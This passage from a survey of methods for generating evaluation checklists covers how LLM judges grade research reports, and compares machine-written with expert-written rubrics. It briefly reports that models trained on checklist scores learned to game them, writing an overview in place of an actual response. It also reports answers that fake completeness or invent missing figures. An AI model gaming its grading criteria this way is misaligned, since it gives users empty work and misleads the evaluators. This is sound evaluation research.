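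The items in CE-Judge's checklist are open questions with no yes or no answers to count, so the list is more like a set of notes for an overall score. It seems to help a small judge. Qwen2.5-7B picked the better answer with an average accuracy of 0.77 on reasoning questions and 0.75 on chats with CE-Judge, compared with 0.64 and 0.72 without it. But the gain may not come from the answer-based items, because Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy took the figures without CE-Judge from another paper, and the method also translates texts into English.

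### Feedback, expert criteria and retrieved sources

Inductive generation starts from people's complaints. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) used comments and star ratings that clinicians had left on an AI medical scribe's notes from about 22,000 consultations. Together the comments were too long to fit in one prompt, so a model read them in batches and turned them into yes/no questions, with "yes" always marking a good note.

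The resulting feedback list of 25 questions caught faults that a directly generated list of 10 did not. When Zhou and colleagues repeated sentences in good notes or shuffled the text, scores fell significantly on the feedback list but not on the direct list. On 109 pairs of notes that clinical experts had compared, the preferred notes scored significantly higher only on the feedback list. Some of the feedback list's advantage may come from its 15 extra questions.

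A checklist built from user feedback can include matters of taste, such as "Prefer past tense", one of the paper's invented examples of a comment. It also can't cover a fault that no user noticed, and building it takes a large collection of comments. *HypoEval*, by Li, Li and Tan, instead proposes deriving detailed rubrics from a small set of human evaluations.

In deductive generation, experts name the general qualities they care about and a model breaks each one into questions, with no need for feedback. Interactive generation also starts from named qualities, but it collects criteria from recordings or simulations of people and models thinking aloud, then groups the criteria and writes questions from them. Zhou and Tan found that, on 100 summaries, the interactive checklist matched experts better than the deductive one on three of four qualities but worse on the fourth, fluency.

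Zhou and Tan's most relevant test for research used rebuttals, the replies that authors write to reviewers of their papers. They took 100 pairs of reviews and rebuttals from a 2019 machine learning conference and scored the rebuttals with four kinds of checklist. The deductive checklist came from three qualities (relevance, argument and communication), and the inductive checklist came from 1,000 sentences in which reviewers described weaknesses. The table gives the correlation between a rebuttal's score and the reviewer's rating of the paper. It also shows how well the score predicted whether the reviewer would change the rating, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

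| Strategy | Correlation with rating | Prediction of a changed rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.253 | 0.587 |
| Contrastive | 0.219 | 0.531 |
| Deductive | 0.267 | 0.668 |
| Inductive | 0.192 | 0.630 |

With 100 pairs, the four correlations are indistinguishable. Only the deductive and inductive lists predicted changed ratings significantly better than chance. This is a small result, and a reviewer may change a rating for many reasons, but it is evidence against the assumption that criteria written for one task must be better than general ones.

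Retrieving sources addresses a different weakness, which is that the generator's memory can be outdated or wrong. Samaya, which makes an AI tool for financial analysts, has people do this research. They first decide the scope of a question, such as the time window and which companies to compare. They then consult only authoritative sources, such as regulatory filings and earnings transcripts, without using any AI tools. They tag every checklist item with at least one source so that a reader can check where it came from. But the scope they choose may exclude options that the question left open, so an analyst who sensibly compares a different group of companies could lose marks.

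### Refining the list

The first draft of a checklist usually needs editing, and the simplest edit is to split compound items, such as those in ACE's hypergraph checklist. The prompts in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) require every item to test exactly one element. RocketEval instead prompts the generator to merge questions that share a context, because fewer questions make grading faster. Splitting is worth the extra judge calls for a research plan, because the point is to find out what went wrong.

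To remove duplicates, Zhou and colleagues converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and linked any two questions whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 (identical directions score 1). Every chain of linked questions formed a group, and GPT-4o wrote one question to replace each group. A group can include questions that have little in common, because the first may resemble the second and the second the third without the first resembling the third. The merged question may then be a compound one, which undoes the earlier splitting.

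The researchers next dropped questions that did not apply to every note, to avoid "not applicable" verdicts. This filter makes sense for a checklist that covers a whole dataset, but it would remove the question about a break between treatments from the supplement trial's checklist, because only crossover designs need one. A generator can instead make the question conditional, or the judge can skip it when it does not apply. Furuhashi and colleagues let their judges answer "n/a".

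A judge must also be able to check each item. Zhou and colleagues tested this by taking ten notes that satisfied a question and rewriting each so that it no longer did. They discarded the question if the judge missed the change in more than three of the ten. This test takes little work and would suit research checklists well, but deliberate rewrites may produce obvious faults. For example, a judge that detects a missing section on blinding may still miss a single sentence that reveals who took the placebo.

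To choose the final list, the researchers searched for the set of questions with the highest value of

αC + (1 − α)D − λk

Here C is the share of users' comments that at least one question addresses, D measures how little the questions overlap in the comments they address, and k is the number of questions. The settings α and λ control the balance between coverage, variety and length. The formula doesn't account for how serious each comment is, so it could drop a question about a rare but dangerous error to keep the list short.

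People can do some of this editing too. Si and colleagues found that some of the model's questions were too generic to separate good matches from bad ones, so they had annotators with research experience remove or revise them.

### A checklist for an unsolved question

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) applies checklists to 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions collected from research papers, trial registries and bodies that set research priorities. A strong model wrote five to eight items for each question and gave each item a weight from 1 to 3. Each item belongs to one of four types. A "must mention" item names a fact, mechanism or method that the answer should include, and a "must acknowledge" item names an uncertainty that the answer should admit. A "must ground" item requires real evidence for a claim, and a "must avoid" item names something the answer should not do, such as presenting an open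 question as settled.

The generator's instructions require each item to be specific to the question and answerable with yes or no. "Identifies AQP4 depolarization as a candidate mechanism" is acceptable, but "Discusses the mechanism well" is not. Every checklist also needs at least one "must acknowledge" item and one "must avoid" item. Without that rule, a generator might list only facts, and a confident answer to a question with no known answer could get full marks.

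One of the questions is whether treatments that target the glymphatic system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. The glymphatic system is a network of channels around the brain's blood vessels that clears away waste. AQP4 is a water channel in the brain's support cells, and suvorexant is a sleeping pill that blocks receptors for orexin, a chemical that keeps people awake. The checklist has seven items:

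| Type | Requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Must mention | Better sleep or orexin blockers such as suvorexant, as ways to increase clearance in preclinical research | 3 |
| Must mention | The location of AQP4 as a key target | 2 |
| Must acknowledge | No therapy aimed specifically at the glymphatic system has entered trials for Alzheimer's | 3 |
| Must acknowledge | Increasing clearance in people may not be enough to alter the disease | 3 |
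| Must ground | Citations of real preclinical evidence | 2 |
| Must avoid | Claiming that these therapies are proven to work in people | 3 |
| Must avoid | Inventing trial results or citations about benefits in people | 2 |

The checklist allows very different answers, because it prescribes no conclusion about whether the treatments will work.

The "must acknowledge" and "must avoid" items are worth 11 of the 18 points, or 61%, and Jeong counts a score of 50% as solving the question. An answer could pass by admitting both uncertainties and making no false claims, without mentioning any mechanism or citing a paper. In practice, models seem to avoid most errors but rarely acknowledge uncertainty. On 656 of the hardest questions, the model GLM-5.1 earned 77.7% of the points for avoiding errors but only 5.5% for acknowledging uncertainty. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, since Jeong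 selected the questions partly because GLM-5.1 had failed them.

The "must ground" item is hard to check because the judge receives the answer and the record of its tool calls, but may have no way to compare a claim with the full paper cited for it. Among 879 answers, Jeong found no detectable link between citing a paper that did not support the claim it was cited for and failing this item. Many of the answers that passed despite a bad citation also contained a good one, so passing was often fair. Still, the item cannot replace a check of each citation, which Jeong carried out separately.

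### Why the "gold" answers were only context

The generator also had a draft answer to consult, written by a language model and labeled "gold" in the dataset. Nearly all the citations in these drafts led to real papers, but an LLM judge examined about 360 citations and found that about 74% did not support the claim they were cited for. A judge from a different model family found almost the same rate in a smaller sample. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, and no medical expert checked their verdicts, so the true rate could be lower.

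Jeong therefore used the drafts only as background for writing the checklists. Answers gained no marks for resembling a draft or for citing the same papers. If the drafts had served as reference answers, an answer that cited the right paper could have lost marks for differing from a draft that cited the wrong one.

Using a draft as background still carries some risk. The full version of the glymphatic "must ground" item names two sets of researchers as examples of suitable evidence. If a generator copied a wrong citation from a draft into an item like that, the error would become part of the grading standard. When a generator uses a draft, every name, number and citation in the checklist needs a separate check.

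### Frozen checklists

Jeong's generator wrote each checklist once, before any grading, and every judge used this frozen checklist unchanged for every answer. A score depends on the checklist as well as the answer. If one supplement protocol is graded on an item about dropouts and another is not, a difference in their scores may have nothing to do with their quality. Judges can also disagree because they are applying different criteria, and Jeong credits freezing with a large rise in inter-judge agreement.

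RocketEval also uses a fixed checklist for each task. This saves money because the expensive model runs only once per task, and the cheap judge can grade any number of answers with the same list. Contrastive checklists can also be fixed, as long as the sample answers used to generate them are not among the answers being evaluated. CE-Judge's checklists can't be fixed because it writes a new one for each answer.

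Freezing a checklist also preserves its mistakes. Two judges may agree perfectly because they apply the same bad item. A frozen checklist also goes out of date. If a therapy aimed at the glymphatic system enters a trial for Alzheimer's next year, an up-to-date answer will fail the first "must acknowledge" item. Jeong accepts that a question is open only as of a certain date, and regards repeated checking as part of maintaining the benchmark. The checklists need the same maintenance, and whenever an item changes, the checklist needs a new version number and old answers need to be regraded.

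With a single frozen list, researchers also can't tell how much the results depend on one run of the generator. A second run might produce different items and lead to a different ranking. To test this, researchers can generate several lists, freeze each one and grade all the answers with every list.

Training a model on checklist scores creates another problem, because the model learns to satisfy the list. Viswanathan and colleagues found that their models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added a general item with the maximum weight to every checklist. It requires the response to answer directly, in a suitable tone and without irrelevant material.

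### Checklists taken from an existing paper

A generator can also extract checklist items from finished research. Si and colleagues did this with 152 papers presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. For each paper, an AI agent received the research idea and had to plan the experiments. A model turned the human researchers' plan into up to 27 questions about its aims, setup, comparisons, measurements and further analyses. The questions had to be about what the researchers planned to do, not what they found. For example, a question could cover whether the agent would test its system without a memory module, but not how much accuracy would drop as a result.

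These items come from decisions that experts made, but together they turn the paper into a reference answer, split into small pieces. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running as an agent, scored 0.36 out of 1 for its experiment plans. It did best on the aims of the experiments, at 0.52, and worst on the setup, at 0.31, which includes the choice of datasets and models. Two good research teams might well share an aim and choose different datasets. Si and colleagues say they measure how closely an agent reconstructs human decisions, and the method is sound for that purpose. If it were used to measure quality, it could penalize a good plan for differing from the paper, which is the same fault as grading the crossover trial against the two-group design.

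Official exam answers cause fewer problems than research papers as a source for checklists, because an exam question usually has a narrow range of correct answers. For open research, a generator could base each item on the purpose of a decision in the paper instead of the decision itself. For example, if a paper tests its system without the memory module, the item could require some way to isolate the module's effect. It would then accept any experiment that does this, not only the paper's own test.

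## How machine-written checklists compare with expert-written ones

A model that cannot reliably do a task may still be able to list what a good answer needs, just as many people who could not run a drug trial know that it needs a placebo. But a model that omits matching the taste of the capsules when it designs the supplement trial will probably also omit it from the checklist. The judge will then pass any protocol with the same flaw.

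Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of machine-written and expert-written checklists in *RubricBench*. They gave the same LLM judges checklists written by different authors and counted how often each judge picked the better of two answers.

### The same judges with different checklists

Zhang and colleagues drew 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections that record which answer is better. General chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, and the rest cover coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. They kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions: the instruction made several demands, including unstated ones (a request to explain blockchain to grandparents, for example, rules out jargon); the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident; or judge models made two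 or more reasoning errors when comparing the answers.

Annotators then wrote a checklist for each instruction without seeing the answers. Two people worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists and removed subjective or non-essential items. Most of the finished checklists have four to six yes/no items.

Each judge compared pairs of answers with no checklist, with a checklist it had written from the instruction, and with the human-written one. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the judge picked the better answer. Guessing would score 50%.

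| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The best published checklist methods reached about 58%. Human checklists typically added another 27 points. GPT-4o mini with a human checklist beat Gemini 3 Pro with one it wrote itself by 13 points, so a weak judge could apply criteria that a much stronger model had failed to write. Newer models have not closed the gap. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) found that, on the same pairs, GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% with no checklist and 60.3% with its own.

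More computation didn't help either. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of sampled criteria from 4 to 32, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57%. Having the models revise their lists changed accuracy by a point at most. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two items drawn at random from the human checklist, compared with about 57% using a complete list of its own. Its accuracy rose to 85.3% with eight human items.

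The 27-point gap would almost certainly be smaller on ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead judges, partly by selecting ones where judge models had already reasoned badly, which is why some judges did worse than chance. In a set with many easy pairs, a judge might reach 85% with its own checklist, and a human checklist could then add at most 15 points. The human checklists also had an advantage in editing, since reviewers tested some of them on other model answers to make sure they separated good from bad.

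The pairs also come from chat and code, not research reports. A checklist for a literature survey may need 20 or 30 items and specialist knowledge, which could make the gap wider or narrower.

### When the task is impossible

One RubricBench task is to write Java code that converts SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and that handles all cases. No program can realistically do that. The human-written checklist requires the answer to say so, define which queries it supports and supply code for those. The generated checklist treats "all cases" as a literal requirement and also requires a particular parsing library and design pattern that the user didn't mention.

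One of the two answers is a partial converter that claims to handle everything, and it passes the generated checklist. The other explains the limits and covers a defined subset, and it fails for being incomplete. Zhang and colleagues call the first answer's fault "misleading completeness". (The paper also uses this instruction to illustrate a mistake that a judge made with a human checklist. There the judge was wrong to choose an answer that compiles but leaves the conversion logic as comments. If both examples describe the same pair, they disagree about which answer deserved to win.)

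In a second example, a user asks for the savings on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The generated checklist tests the arithmetic, so an answer that makes up a rate of 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate.

Research tasks can have the same defect. Suppose a task calls for a trial with ten volunteers that will settle whether a supplement works. The best response is that ten people are too few, but a checklist made only by breaking the task into parts would include items on how to randomise them. Jeong's rule that every checklist must include something the answer should acknowledge partly guards against this, provided the generator detects the flaw in the task.

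### Missing items and unnecessary ones

Zhang and colleagues also compared the items themselves. For five generation methods, they measured recall (the share of human items that at least one generated item matches) and a "hallucination rate" (the share of generated items that match no human item).

| Method | Items per checklist | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
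| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

CheckEval, which starts from general qualities that people chose, had the highest recall. The other methods missed more than half of what the annotators considered essential.

"Hallucination" is a harsh word for the other measure, because an item can be valid without appearing on a short human list. Longer generated lists also tend to have higher hallucination rates. If a human checklist has five items and a generated one has fifteen, two-thirds of the generated items count as hallucinations even when the other five match the human items one for one. Length doesn't explain TICK's results, since its lists are about as long as the human ones and recover only a quarter of the human items.

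Ratings of the items suggest that many of the extra ones are unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues rated 574 human-written and 732 generated items for how strictly each is worded and how much the instruction needs it. Items that were strict but hardly needed made up 13.7% of the generated set and 8.4% of the human-written set. One such item is the requirement for a particular parsing library, which can cause a good answer to fail.

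Such recall figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) compared generated and expert checklists for 105 health questions in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. Their combined measure of precision and recall fell from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when they gave the matching model a stricter definition of similarity. Comparing one paper's recall with another's is therefore unsafe.

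Skalnes and colleagues proposed a test that does not require matching. They had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its own answers until they passed every item on a generated checklist, then counted how many previously failed expert items the edited answers now passed. Checklists from Qwen3.8-27B produced no improvement, and checklists from Claude Opus 5 produced a small but statistically significant one. Having the model edit answers to fail the generated items had a much larger effect, causing them to fail many more expert items as well.

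Generated checklists may therefore be better at catching a bad answer than at showing how to improve a decent one. This would be expected if models tend to overlook the same things. A strong model's answer still fails the expert items the model did not think of, and another model may also miss them when it writes a checklist.

### Finding items and choosing among them

A generator can miss an expert item because it fails to identify the item, or because it identifies the item but leaves it out of the checklist. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tried to separate these two failures on four legal due-diligence tasks, in which a lawyer examines documents before a company signs a deal. Experts wrote 58 to 73 items for each task. With a single prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol covered just under 80% of these items.

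Karkehabadi and colleagues then had the model search the documents in several ways, such as going clause by clause or following each company and person across documents. This produced 336 to 478 candidate items per task, which together covered 87.6% of the expert items. Each new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, whereas generating more items in the same way added at most 1.5 points. This fits the RubricBench finding that extra sampling helps little.

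Cutting the pool to a usable length removed most of the coverage. The 60 top-ranked candidates covered only 34.9% of the expert items, although someone with the expert list could have picked 60 that matched the full pool's 87.6%. The ranking favoured candidates that resembled many others, so near-duplicates could crowd out an item that appeared only once. The low figure reflects this crude ranking and doesn't prove that models cannot choose well. The same model also decided which items matched, and no human checked its decisions.

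Sun and colleagues used human preferences to train a system to choose grading criteria. GPT-OSS-120B compared better and worse answers from HelpSteer3, a large preference dataset, and wrote general criteria that distinguished them. A small network then learned which criteria to use for each instruction. With six criteria per instruction, the system scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for human checklists and 59.0% for checklists the judge wrote itself.

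This nearly closes the gap without anyone writing a checklist, but it took more than 36,000 human preferences. HelpSteer3 is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of text with the test, but the two sets may still contain similar requests and reflect the same annotators' tastes. Collecting that many preferences for experiment plans or literature surveys would be very expensive, because each comparison could take a specialist hours.

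### Checklists written without a model

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists written entirely by people. The benchmark has 101 research prompts in nine fields, from AI and history to consumer questions, and 2,593 checklist items, or 20 to 43 per prompt. One person proposed a prompt and its checklist, a second gave feedback until both people were satisfied, and a third independently did the final review. Some items cover requirements that the prompt doesn't state, such as mentioning a treatment's side effects when the user asks for an explanation of the treatment.

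Sharma and colleagues use "expert" loosely, for someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing and evaluating tasks and who chose familiar fields. Such a person need not be a specialist in each prompt's subject. They would certainly put blinding on the checklist for the supplement trial, but might not know how long the break in a crossover trial should last.

Sharma and colleagues also had an LLM expand each human-written checklist item with qualifiers and examples, then compared the judge's yes/no verdicts with those of human graders. The table gives the macro F1 for reports from three research systems.

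| System that wrote the reports | Original items | Items expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.721 | 0.528 |

This is a large drop. In a separate comparison, short examples in the original items raised macro F1 by 0.01 to 0.03, so extra detail is not harmful in itself. Sharma and colleagues think that the model's additions changed the meaning and emphasis of the items. For example, an item might require a justification for the number of volunteers. If the expanded version also required a formula and a dropout rate, a sound protocol could fail it.

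The test shows only that one way of rewriting good items made them worse. It does not cover checklists that a model writes from scratch, so the paper's conclusion that automated expansion cannot replace expert curation is broader than the evidence. The reason for the drop also depends on what the human graders used. If they graded with the original items, part of their disagreement with the judge comes from applying different criteria.

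Sharma and colleagues refuse even model drafts because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. A reviewer who starts from a model's list may correct the wording of its items without noticing that an important one is missing. This is plausible, especially since omissions are so common in RubricBench, but Sharma and colleagues offer no experiment to support it. To save effort, *Xpertbench* (2026) instead has Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the checklist from the task and an expert's reference answer, and experts then rework it.

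*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps annotators from anchoring on the machine's checklist. Annotators write at least three items of their own before they see either the answer or the machine's checklist. They grade the answer with those items, then compare the two lists. The same procedure could test for anchoring if a second group of annotators started from the machine's list and researchers counted the omissions each group caught.

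### Expert guidance in place of expert items

Experts can also write general instructions once and leave the individual checklists to models. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does this for financial research. Experts wrote principles about evidence, calculation and how to allot points. Models used these principles to draft a bank of reusable criteria for 200 kinds of task, and the experts screened the criteria. For each new question, GPT-5.6 Sol researches the correct figures and writes the checklist, and Claude Opus 5 reopens the sources and recalculates every value. Neither model sees an expert checklist or any of the answers to be graded.

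Lee and colleagues compared FinAutoRubric's checklists with expert checklists from three finance benchmarks. They counted an expert item as covered only if a generated item had the same requirement and the same expected value, such as the correct debt ratio. FinAutoRubric covered 60.8% of the expert items on BigFinanceBench, 40.7% on FrontierFinance and 80.8% on Finance Agent Benchmark. The best of five simpler methods, a single prompt to the same model, covered 32.5%, 32.9% and 46.4%, respectively.

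The next table, which covers BigFinanceBench, shows why the expected values matter. The last column gives Kendall's τ, comparing how the generated and expert checklists rank eight answers.

| Method | Expert items covered, ignoring values | Covered with the expert's value | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qworld | 91.8% | 24.1% | 0.423 |
| EvalAgent | 89.9% | 24.2% | 0.491 |
| FinAutoRubric | 77.7% | 60.8% | 0.616 |
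| TICK | 74.1% | 20.5% | 0.522 |
| RocketEval | 70.2% | 22.2% | 0.499 |
| Single prompt | 65.1% | 32.5% | 0.488 |

Qworld expands a question into scenarios and perspectives before writing criteria. Its criteria cover nearly everything the experts thought of when matching ignores specific values, but its rankings agree least with the experts' rankings, on this benchmark and on the other two. Lee and colleagues conclude that counting matches without values rewards listing many topics. A long list will contain most of what an expert would check, but a wrong debt ratio satisfies an item that only requires an answer to give a company's debt ratio.

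For open-ended research, where many items have no single correct value, a checklist can be just as uninformative. For instance, if an item requires only that the protocol discuss sample size, a protocol that discusses it badly would pass.

FinAutoRubric's agreement with expert scoring is good but not always the best. Its τ was 0.510 on FrontierFinance, slightly below EvalAgent's 0.536, and 0.678 on Finance Agent Benchmark, where its lead over TICK was within the margin of error. It also reproduces expert rankings better than expert scores. The score it gave an answer differed from the expert-checklist score by an average of 19 to 22 points on a 100-point scale.

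Some of that disagreement comes from flaws in the expert checklists. In a blind test, three in-house analysts each compared the expert and generated checklists for 45 questions and chose the one they would rather grade with. They preferred the generated checklist in 107 of 135 judgments and the expert one in 21, with 7 ties. On FrontierFinance, where agreement with expert scoring was lowest, they favoured the generated checklist 42 to 2 and complained that the expert checklists required facts nobody had asked for. Three of the 45 expert checklists contained factual errors. One stated that Intel's data centre revenue fell in 2024, when in fact it grew.

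The analysts were not outsiders, and the two kinds of checklist used different point formats, so the analysts may have learned to tell them apart by style. But they also found real faults in the generated lists. For example, all three objected to one that gave half its points to a new chief executive's name and starting date, although the question was mostly about the share price.

It is hard to say how much of this success is due to expert guidance, because Lee and colleagues did not test a version without any. Without the bank of reusable criteria, coverage on BigFinanceBench fell from 60.8% to 56.0% and τ from 0.616 to 0.581. Without the second model's reviews, they fell further, to 41.9% and 0.523. The results show that guidance, research and checking together narrow the gap, and suggest that checking helps more than the reusable criteria.

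### Authorship and specificity

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) compared model-written and human-written criteria more generally. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for four collections of dialogues, chat answers and summaries, then graded texts with their own criteria and with human ones. The models wrote five to eight criteria for each collection as a whole, so the study tested fixed rubrics.

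The five models graded summaries of biomedical papers much less reliably than dialogues, whether the criteria came from Llama or from humans. With Llama's criteria, the intraclass correlation between the models' scores was 0.73 to 0.81 for dialogues, depending on the criterion, but −0.02 to 0.19 for the summaries. With human criteria, the rank correlation between the models' scores and human ratings was 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogues but −0.09 to 0.30 for the summaries.

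Siro and colleagues had each model score the same texts with and without worked examples in the prompt. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the two sets of scores agreed more often under human-written criteria than under the model's own. These consistency figures don't support the paper's conclusion that models interpret their own criteria better than human ones.

Having people write the criteria made a large difference in RubricBench but little difference in this study of biomedical summaries. This is probably because RubricBench's annotators wrote specific items for each instruction, while the biomedical study's human criteria were general qualities such as coherence.

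### What an expert checklist costs

Sharma and colleagues report more than 2,800 hours of human work on ResearchRubrics, or about 28 hours per task. At that rate, checklists for the 10,000 tasks in DeepResearch Arena would take about 280,000 hours. Generating a checklist with a single prompt to a model takes minutes at most. FinAutoRubric allows its models up to 110 minutes per question, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge is slower and more expensive than simpler methods.

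*FinResearchBench II* (2026) argues for working without experts at this stage. The researchers generated a large pool of candidate items for 104 financial questions and had LLM judges apply them to reports. After checking on a sample that the judges agreed well enough with human experts, they kept the items that produced consistent verdicts and separated strong reports from weak ones. The retained items clearly separated ten commercial research systems.

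Filtering for checklist items that separate systems is useful for ranking them, but it tends to discard any item that every system fails, even if that item concerns their most important shared weakness. The filter also can't add an item that no model proposed.

How much a missing checklist item matters depends on what the grades are for. If two systems both tend to omit the break between treatments in a crossover trial, leaving it off the checklist will hardly affect their ranking. The gap matters much more to a researcher who wants to know whether a particular protocol is sound, and to a developer who trains a model on the scores, because the model gets no reward for adding the break.

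To reduce the work for experts, an expert could write only the two or three most important items, before seeing any draft, and leave the rest to a model. The RubricBench result with two human items makes this look promising, but none of these studies tested such a mixed checklist.

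## How the judge scores each item

Suppose the checklist for the supplement trial includes the item "Nobody in contact with the participants can tell which capsules are placebos". Page one of the protocol describes the trial as double-blind. On page four, a nurse hands out capsules from bottles labelled A and B, and the key to the labels hangs on the wall of the same room. The item should fail because the nurse can use the key to identify the placebos, but a judge will fail it only if it finds the passage on page four and makes that inference.

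*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from RubricBench's) includes a typical prompt for scoring an item. The judge receives the conversation, which ends with the answer, and a single item. It returns a short explanation and then "true" or "false". If an item has several parts, the answer must meet all of them. If an item gives examples after "such as", the answer doesn't have to include every example. If an item describes a fault, "true" means the answer has the fault.

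The rule about faults is easy to get wrong. For the item "Reveals which capsules are placebos", the careless protocol should get "true", although that looks like a pass. The item has a negative weight, so "true" lowers the protocol's score. A judge that answers "false" because the protocol is bad removes the penalty.

Sharma and colleagues give the judge the report and the item's title, category and weight, but their published template omits the research question, so each item must make sense without it. Their judge returns a three-level verdict, a confidence figure, its reasoning, quotations from the report and a list of what is missing. The quotations are probably the most useful part for a human checker, who can search the report for them. ACE's judge is given the question but not the weight. Neither team tested whether knowing an item's weight changes the verdict.

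### Two ways to misread an item

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges score single items correctly. Each of its 2,458 cases has an output, one item and a human yes-or-no label for whether the output meets the item. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report, with an average length of 7,100 tokens. In the rest it is a record of a coding agent at work, with an average length of 49,400 tokens. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's success rates on met and unmet items) for six of the 18 models and for human annotators.

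| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

On research reports, the best judge does as well as the annotators. But the items were cleaner than those on most checklists, because Peng and colleagues had removed any that were subjective, that combined several independent conditions or that nobody could settle from the evidence provided. A judge would probably do worse on items like ACE's, which combine many requirements.

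Reading through the strongest judges' errors turned up two main kinds. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence as if it met the whole item, for example by passing the supplement protocol on blinding because it contains the word "double-blind". In the second, the judge adds requirements that the item doesn't contain, such as particular wording, and might fail a sound protocol for not naming the person who holds the key.

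Judges tend to make different kinds of errors. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tended to accept near-matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. The three judges' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on average, which suggests that a panel of different judges could correct many individual errors, provided all its members are good. In *Autorubric*, which presents a software framework for checklist grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a majority vote among Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.1-8B on a set of chatbot conversations. The panel matched 57.1% of the reference labels exactly, while Gemini 3 Flash alone matched 60.4%.

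Running the same judge several times and taking the majority vote helps a little. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain comes within three to five votes. Further votes average out random variation, but they can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

They also tried a stricter prompt on a fifth of the cases. It changed six judges' scores by between −4.0 and +1.0 points on research reports, but by between −9.2 (Kimi K2.6) and +11.8 (Qwen3.5-27B) on coding records. A harsh prompt like ACE's may therefore correct a lenient judge but make a well-calibrated one less accurate, so it should be tested on the judge that will use it.

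### Yes or no, three levels or a rating

Many items are only partly met. For example, a protocol might call for randomising volunteers without specifying the method. The judge can give this half credit on a three-level scale, but must choose between full credit and none on a yes-or-no scale.

Sharma and colleagues compared yes-or-no verdicts with a three-level scale, using nine human annotators and reports from three research systems. The macro F1 between judge and humans was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts, depending on the judge and the system, and 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good answers from bad.

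The comparison can't support that conclusion, because every judge in it used three levels rather than answering yes or no. The researchers got the yes-or-no figures from the same verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Merging two categories can only remove disagreements, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a human and a judge each mark 100 items:

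| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: satisfied | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Human: partially | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Human: not satisfied | 0 | 7 | 23 |

The F1 scores for the three levels are 0.89, 0.40 and 0.78, so their average, macro F1, is 0.69. After "partially" is merged with "not satisfied", both remaining levels have an F1 of 0.89. Macro F1 therefore rises by 0.20, although the judge's verdicts have not changed. It rises because the 13 disagreements between "partially" and "not satisfied" no longer count as errors, and the difficult middle level no longer makes up a third of the average.

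In Sharma and colleagues' data, macro F1 is on average 0.19 lower before merging than after. A judge guessing at random among three equally common levels would show nearly the same difference, with a macro F1 of 0.33 before merging and 0.50 after. Most or all of the difference could therefore come from having more categories to get wrong. The figures do show that judges and people often disagree about the middle level.

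Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with *DRBench Pro*, a benchmark whose items come from facts linked in Wikipedia. They compared three judges with human labels on 3,695 items from 12 reports. They also merged the lower two levels after judging.

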